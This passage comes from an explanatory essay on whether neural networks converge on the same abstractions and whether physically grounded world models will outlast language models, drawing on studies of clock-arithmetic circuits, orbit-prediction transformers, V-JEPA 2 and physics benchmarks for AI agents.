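Olah and colleagues then trained a network in which they forced half of the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It classified pictures very badly, because they had not tuned it, but it learned counterparts of many features in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries and the direction of fur. The generic network and the equivariant one therefore arrived at similar features, though both had learned from the same collection of photographs and people had picked out the matching features by eye. The symmetry that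 InceptionV1 learned was also imperfect, since some sets of copies had gaps and individual neurons could have slightly different connections from the rest of their set.

### Which algorithm does a network learn?

Researchers know of no correct algorithm for interpreting photographs that they could compare a network with, so they also train small networks on the operations of a mathematical group. There they can check every answer and try to work out the network's whole calculation. The simplest such task is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2.

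In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved this kind of problem with angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270 degrees and 5 to 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with standard trigonometric formulas. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of that answer's angle from the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but 3 o'clock is only 30 degrees away and scores 0.87. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation with all angles multiplied by other numbers. Multiplying by 5 puts 3 o'clock 150 degrees away, where it scores −0.87, while the correct answer still scores 1.

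Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this to any finite group. They proposed that networks replace each member of the group with a matrix, multiply the matrices and check which answer matches the product. The same mathematics determines how features rotate in tensor field networks. They reported that networks consistently learned this algorithm, but called their evidence for universality mixed because most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and which sets a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

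Other researchers disputed the algorithm itself. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the set of all permutations that move the third item to first place. If one permutation moves the third item to fifth place and the next moves the fifth item to first, their combination must belong to this set. Enough facts like this determine the combined permutation without any matrix multiplication. The two accounts are easy to confuse because a pattern that depends only on cosets can also be written in terms of the matrices.

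Even for clock addition, researchers found more than one method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a second team found an alternative, called the "Pizza" algorithm, and that later work in 2025 grouped all the known methods under an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each set of angles narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

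Whether networks converge depends on how abstractly one describes them. The individual weights and angles vary between networks, but a more general description may fit them all. Some descriptions are so general that they would fit almost any successful network, so finding that networks share a description is informative only if it rules out some ways of solving the task.

Recent work has extended the analysis beyond addition. On a clock with a prime number of hours, multiplication of non-zero numbers becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses this to explain how a transformer multiplies. On a six-hour clock, for example, multiplication does not form a group, because doubling sends both 1 and 4 to 2 and so cannot be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) found that for some clocks like this, a transformer seemed to divide the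 numbers into classes and use a group-like method within each. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) provides theoretical support for the general pattern. All these tasks have an exact algebraic structure and few possible inputs, which makes a compact solution unusually easy to find.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Two models can agree with each other and with all their training data without having learned the underlying law. In the two-atom example, if both models had learned the straight-line formula, they would agree at every distance and both be wrong about longer bonds.

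In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in a transformer trained on planetary orbits. The 109-million-parameter model learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, using the rule that they are ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained why they are ellipses and could be applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer's knowledge was like Kepler's or Newton's.

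Their test, called an inductive bias probe, works as follows:

1. They create many small data sets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They train a fresh copy of the model a little further on each data set.
3. They check how each copy extends what it has learned to new inputs. If the model relies on the true state, it should treat inputs with similar states alike.
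4. They compare the results with those of a reference model that receives the true state directly.

The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also trained it to predict gravitational force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One depended only on the planet's mass. The same search found the correct law every time for the reference model.

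Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks usually proposed legal moves, but when trained further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had learned enough about the board to propose legal moves but not enough for other tasks.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed knowledge the model already had. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained transformer, fitting only a linear readout (a weighted sum of its internal activity) to predict the force. The table shows each method's performance on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

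| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear readout from the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole transformer | 0.05 |

A formula fitted to the readout from the unchanged transformer included an inverse-square term, but also terms that are not in Newton's law. Retraining weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance but not of mass. This may be because every star in the retraining data had the same mass, which put little pressure on the model to keep a general description.

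Retraining a model to test it can also make it look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, the original networks predicted poorly and a linear readout found almost no information about energy. After full retraining, the correlation with the true energy was 0.71, because the networks had learned about energy during that step.

This is a good reason to distrust retraining as a measure of what a model contains, but it does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. They had already pointed out that several descriptions of a system may be readable from a network, and a readout cannot show which one the network uses. The transformer can contain information about force before retraining and still fail to use it when learning a new task, which matters to anyone who wants to apply the model to new problems.

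### Kepler and Newton from the same data

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) responded by changing the transformer's inductive bias. In the original experiment, the model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. It had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not grow. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. The table shows how accurately a linear readout could recover two kinds of quantity.

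| Past positions available | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 past positions, the model fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as in Kepler's account of orbits. When it was given only two, it calculated a force from the current state, which is closer to Newton's account. The 100-position model predicted the orbit more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two on prediction accuracy alone would therefore have picked the less Newtonian model.

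The bias towards locality in time made the difference, not rotation symmetry. Liu and colleagues regard it as a minimal assumption, but it removes much of the model's choice about what to learn. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 13 and then to 15. At constant speed it would have reached 16, so the shortfall of 1 measures its acceleration. Any model that accurately predicts the third position from the first two has almost calculated the acceleration, which for a planet of fixed mass is equivalent to the force. The high score for force is therefore weaker evidence of a general law than it seems. Every simulated star also had the same gravitational strength, and the researchers did not test the model on new tasks, so they only speculate that it would generalise better.

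The same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, found different summaries depending on how much of the past it could see. This counts against the idea that there is a single best abstraction that every learner will find. But both summaries are real features of the physics, and the theory of natural abstractions partly predicts when each should appear. The size, shape and direction of the ellipse stay constant along an orbit, while the force usually changes from moment to moment. According to the Telephone Theorem, only conserved quantities remain informative over long distances, and the model that could see further into the past recorded these quantities most accurately.

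### What would a usable law look like inside a model?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, offer a precise requirement for world models. Let r convert the true state s into the model's internal state, let F be the true law of motion and let G be the model's version of it. For every action a, the model should satisfy

r(F(s, a)) = G(r(s), a).

Converting the world's state into the model's internal state and then letting the model predict must give the same result as letting the world change and then converting its new state. This condition has the same form as the definition of equivariance, with the passage of time in place of a rotation. The internal state must also keep all the information in the true state, because a model that represented every state by the same number would satisfy the condition trivially.

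Researchers tested three leading kinds of world model on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Models that learned from camera images could score well on a task even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. The predictions went wrong partly because the models estimated velocities poorly. The scores could stay high partly because the parts of a model that choose actions can make up for bad predictions. When the researchers removed those parts from one model, TD-MPC2, and planned with its predictions alone, its scores dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

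A version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks received the true physical state instead of images. Across those tasks, its scores did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of its internal predictions. Success on a task is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the law of motion that governs the task.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical system under 25 sets of conditions. Scaling, pretraining and more complex data improved some results, but none consistently made the models reliable under unfamiliar conditions.

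## Will physically grounded models outlast language models?

Physically grounded models will probably not outlast language models, if that means language models fall out of use. By late 2026 language models could do expert-level calculations in theoretical physics, partly by writing and running simulations. Specialised physical models remain faster and more precise at their own tasks, so the two seem more likely to be used together than to replace each other. The question is also ambiguous, because "physically grounded" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one kind of grounded model often isn't evidence for another.

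### What "physically grounded" can mean

Erik Bekkers locates grounding in a model's architecture. He argues in the abstract of *Grounded Representation Learning Through Equivariant Deep Learning*, a talk for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, that equivariant networks are "precisely the class of architectures that excel" at preserving the geometric and physical origins of data. *Grounding Continuous Representations in Geometry* (2025), by Wessels, Knigge and colleagues including Bekkers, gives the idea an exact form. Their network describes a signal, such as a picture, by a cloud of points with features attached, and if the signal turns, the cloud turns with it. They report clear improvements over descriptions without geometry, on tasks from classification to forecasting.

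Other researchers look for grounding in the training data. Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. He wants these models to learn from video and other sensor data to predict the results of actions. He says today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of pictures and co-founded World Labs, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in TIME's *Spatial Intelligence Is AI's Next Frontier*. Li describes world models as a new type of generative model, but LeCun thinks generating every detail of a scene is a mistake.

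A model can also be grounded by connecting it to a simulator or an experiment. World Labs' Marble turns text or pictures into a three-dimensional scene. According to Radical Ventures, which has invested in the company, Marble also outputs the solid surfaces that a physics engine needs to calculate collisions. The learned model supplies the shapes, and conventional software with the laws of mechanics written into it calculates the motion. This split makes sense if learned world models are weak at mechanics. Such models lacked physics, according to the notes to *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the founders of World Labs.

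### Who predicts the end of language models?

Yann LeCun thinks physically grounded models will outlast language models. In January 2025 he gave language models a "shelf life" of "probably three to five years", according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody sensible would use them after that, "at least not as the central component of an AI system".

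His deadline therefore falls between January 2028 and January 2030. The prediction is only about the central component, so LeCun would be right if a robot in 2030 planned its movements with a world model and used a language model only to understand instructions. He expects something like this. In a later interview in *AI for the Real World* with Gamble, whose fund backs AMI Labs, he said that "language will serve as an interface to a system that thinks".

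LeCun is more cautious about how soon world models will reach human-level intelligence. At Brown in April 2026, he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path towards it. That period ends in 2031, after his deadline for language models, so world models would have to displace language models before anyone could be sure how far they could go.

Li makes a weaker claim. She calls world models AI's next frontier, but World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) credits language models with "an extraordinary command of concepts, vocabulary, and reasoning". She treats the physical world as a different subject from text and doesn't predict that language models will disappear. Bekkers's abstract doesn't mention language models.

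### A world model made of ordinary transformers

V-JEPA 2, a model LeCun helped develop at Meta, shows how widely the meanings of "physically grounded" differ. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers. A second network predicts the lists that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for the hidden parts, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct any pixels.

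LeCun explains the reason with the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not which way. Suppose it falls left or right equally often. A model that minimises the squared error of each pixel does best by predicting the average of the two pictures, which contains two half-transparent pens. A model that predicts an abstract description can predict that the pen will be lying down.

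This objection doesn't apply to video generators that produce one possible future at a time, such as diffusion models. Some now reproduce a pendulum's swing quite well. But they still have to fill in details that don't matter for planning, so LeCun's method may at least save computation.

LeCun's argument is also close to the theory of natural abstractions. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also uses the gas laws as an example, and argues that science and intelligence are both rooted in keeping what helps prediction and discarding the rest. Predictability alone is not enough, because an encoder that always output the same number would be perfectly predictable. V-JEPA 2's training therefore includes measures to prevent this.

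To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The robot receives a picture of the goal, generates many possible movements and predicts the abstract description that each would lead to. It chooses the movements whose predicted description is closest to the goal's, makes the first one and plans again. The table gives success rates from ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories that were not in the training data. Octo is an earlier model that maps pictures directly to movements.

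| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot training | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator, in one of the laboratories. Choosing each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and no attempt to pick up and place an object succeeded. This supports LeCun's preference for abstract prediction, although the planner could test only a tenth as many possible movements at each step with Cosmos as with V-JEPA 2.

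None of this supports built-in rotation symmetry, because V-JEPA 2's encoder is a Vision Transformer and both of its predictors are transformers. In the collision experiments of Brehmer and colleagues, the standard transformer used compute less efficiently than the equivariant one. If that result carried over to video, it would be a reason to change V-JEPA 2's architecture. V-JEPA 2's success with robots also does not show that Bekkers is wrong, because nobody has compared it with an otherwise similar equivariant model.

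V-JEPA 2 has trouble with viewpoint. It must infer the direction of the robot's axes from the camera image, but the robot's base is often out of view. The team manually tried different camera positions until one worked. Built-in symmetry alone would not fix this, because the image lacks the information needed to determine the axes.

The two approaches can be combined. The Kempner Institute's *Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks* describes work on extending equivariance from fixed transformations, such as a single rotation, to data that change over time.

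### Why physical models might last

Models become outdated even when the symmetries built into them remain correct. Newer equivariant potentials have overtaken NequIP, for example. Language models can also use exact laws by writing them into a program. The permanence of physical laws is therefore a good reason to expect the laws to stay in use, but a poor reason to expect any particular kind of network to last.

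A stronger argument is that text is an indirect record of the world. LeCun supports it with a calculation. A large language model trains on up to about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or nearly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, which comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

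By this measure, a small child has seen as much data as the language model has read.

Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though. Successive moments of vision are almost identical, while a short sentence in a textbook can summarise thousands of experiments. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks it contains a lot of information about how things move. The calculation is also an argument only against training on text alone. Li acknowledges that language models also trained on pictures and other media have acquired some basic spatial awareness.

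The best argument for specialised models is their cost and precision. The leading language model in a recent physics test cost about $2.33 per problem. At that price, the million force calculations in a nanosecond of molecular dynamics would cost over $2 million, while an interatomic potential could do them all on a single GPU. LeCun told Manyika that the AI models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he hopes for more general ones. This is a good reason to expect specialised models to stay in use, but language models could stay in use too.

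### What language models can do in physics

For the physics test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. The agents, which are language models that can use tools, received no hints. They could write and run programs in both versions of the test, but search the web in only one.

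| Language model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent attempted each version of the set only once, so small differences mean little. The experts at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but then found mistakes in their own solutions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and also found faulty evaluations, along with scores close to the maximum.

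These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim in January 2025 that language models could not reason or do complex planning. He has since made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. Much of theoretical physics could fall under the same exception. Most of the 50 problems also extend known results by known methods, and the good scores without web search suggest that the models have memorised much of the literature.

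Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. It required finding a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Going from data to a law is the step that separated Newton from Kepler, and the transformer trained on planetary orbits also had trouble with it. A single failure is weak evidence, especially since the solution relied on a trick in the question's wording. But the test mostly measures whether agents can calculate with existing theories.

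Research requires more than this. Chandra and colleagues report that agents have solved famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on published research, reports that models often complete individual derivations without meeting every requirement of the research problem, and sometimes apply a calculation outside the conditions under which the theory holds.

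### Space, motion and sensors

Language models have a weaker record on tasks that involve seeing and moving. In a November 2025 essay quoted in the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Spatial Intelligence*, Li wrote that leading models trained on both pictures and text rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and failed to find their way through mazes. Her assessment is a year old and predates every model in the table above, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty remains.

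More recently, *PhysicsFormer* (2026) describes a network that learned physics from a robot simulator and passes its output to DistilGPT-2, a very small language model. The combined system has only 171 million parameters. It answered 69.2 per cent of questions about the causes of events in videos of colliding objects, compared with 62.5 per cent for Llama 3.3, 59.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 59.0 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Age also limits this result, because those three models are several generations old. In addition, the link between the two parts of the small system had trained on questions from the same collection as the test. The result shows that a learned physical model can make up for a great deal of size, but it does not measure what current language models can do.

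LeCun relies more on what machines still cannot do. He points out in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that there are no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. At the same event, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor signals, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). But the lack of such machines counts against every current approach. V-JEPA 2 could grasp a box only a quarter of the time, and it needed intermediate pictures to pick up and place an object.

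The two kinds of model may also be used for different work. AMI Labs aims at factories, engines and other industrial systems, where sensor readings matter more than text. World models could dominate there without replacing language models in law, programming or research.

### Language models that run physical models

A language model can also hand the physics to another program. One of Chandra and colleagues' problems concerns a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and asks for the width of the first disturbances that develop just above the surface. The expected solution has four steps:

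1. Set up a three-dimensional grid around the plate.
2. Solve the Navier–Stokes equations on the grid as the flow develops.
3. Extract the velocities at the required height.
4. Measure the width of the disturbances.

Astra got the right answer with web search available. It had at most eight hours on a virtual machine with four gigabytes of memory.

Here the physical grounding comes from the equations, which treat every direction in space alike. A program that solves them has the same symmetry, apart from errors caused by the grid, and nobody had to build it into the language model. The agent also predicts a physical outcome it has not observed, which LeCun says language models cannot do. He could reply that the solver makes the prediction and the language model only manipulates symbols. That describes the parts fairly, but a user who wants to know how the fluid will behave needs only the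 combined system to be right.

Tools of this kind are becoming common in tests of AI research. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which evaluates agents on whole research projects, cites a toolkit for automating physics simulations with language models and a benchmark in which agents run quantum simulations from start to finish. Results from *PHYRD* suggest that tools help, since four of the five models fully solved more problems with tools on one of its two sets of tasks.

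The solver in the flat-plate problem uses equations that people wrote down, but a learned model could take its place. For example, an agent might choose a promising crystal and call PET or DPA-4 to calculate its vibrations. *PhysicsFormer* combines a language model with a learned physical model. Assran and colleagues did the same with V-JEPA 2 by joining its encoder to a language model. The pair scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was the best result for a system of about 8 billion parameters. In both cases, the physical model feeds its internal numbers into the language model, but the language model cannot decide when to call the physical model or replace it with a better one.

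LeCun also expects a future with both kinds of model, but with the world model directing the work and language playing a peripheral role. In the flat-plate problem, the language model directs the work by selecting what to simulate, writing the program and interpreting the result. Both arrangements keep language models in use, so the disagreement is about which model should do the planning.

### What would count as evidence?

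Each version of the claim makes different predictions. An experiment that refuted one could leave the others untouched.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will lose their central role by January 2030 | Most leading AI systems plan by searching a learned world model and use language mainly to communicate | Language models still choose the plan in most leading systems |
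| Physical models need built-in symmetry | Equivariant models stay ahead at equal running time as models and data sets grow | Models that learn the symmetry take a lasting lead, including on small data sets |
| Acting in the world requires training mainly on video or sensor data | A video-trained model controls unfamiliar machines better than a language-model agent with the same sensors and compute | The language-model agent does equally well |
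| Language models will use physical models as tools | Agents lose much of their accuracy or cost far more when they cannot call a solver or learned physical model | Agents do as well without such tools, or physical models do as well without an agent |

Evidence about built-in symmetry would have little bearing on language models. If PET outperformed every equivariant potential, Bekkers's version of grounding would look less necessary, but PET is a specialised physical model, trained on atomic structures rather than text.

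LeCun's forecast also needs a firm definition of a language model. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that systems that generate many lines of reasoning and select the best "are no longer pure LLMs". If such systems don't count as language models, he could claim that the replacement has already begun. A fair test would specify in advance which systems to compare, then check in 2030 whether a network trained mainly to predict text still determines what those systems do.
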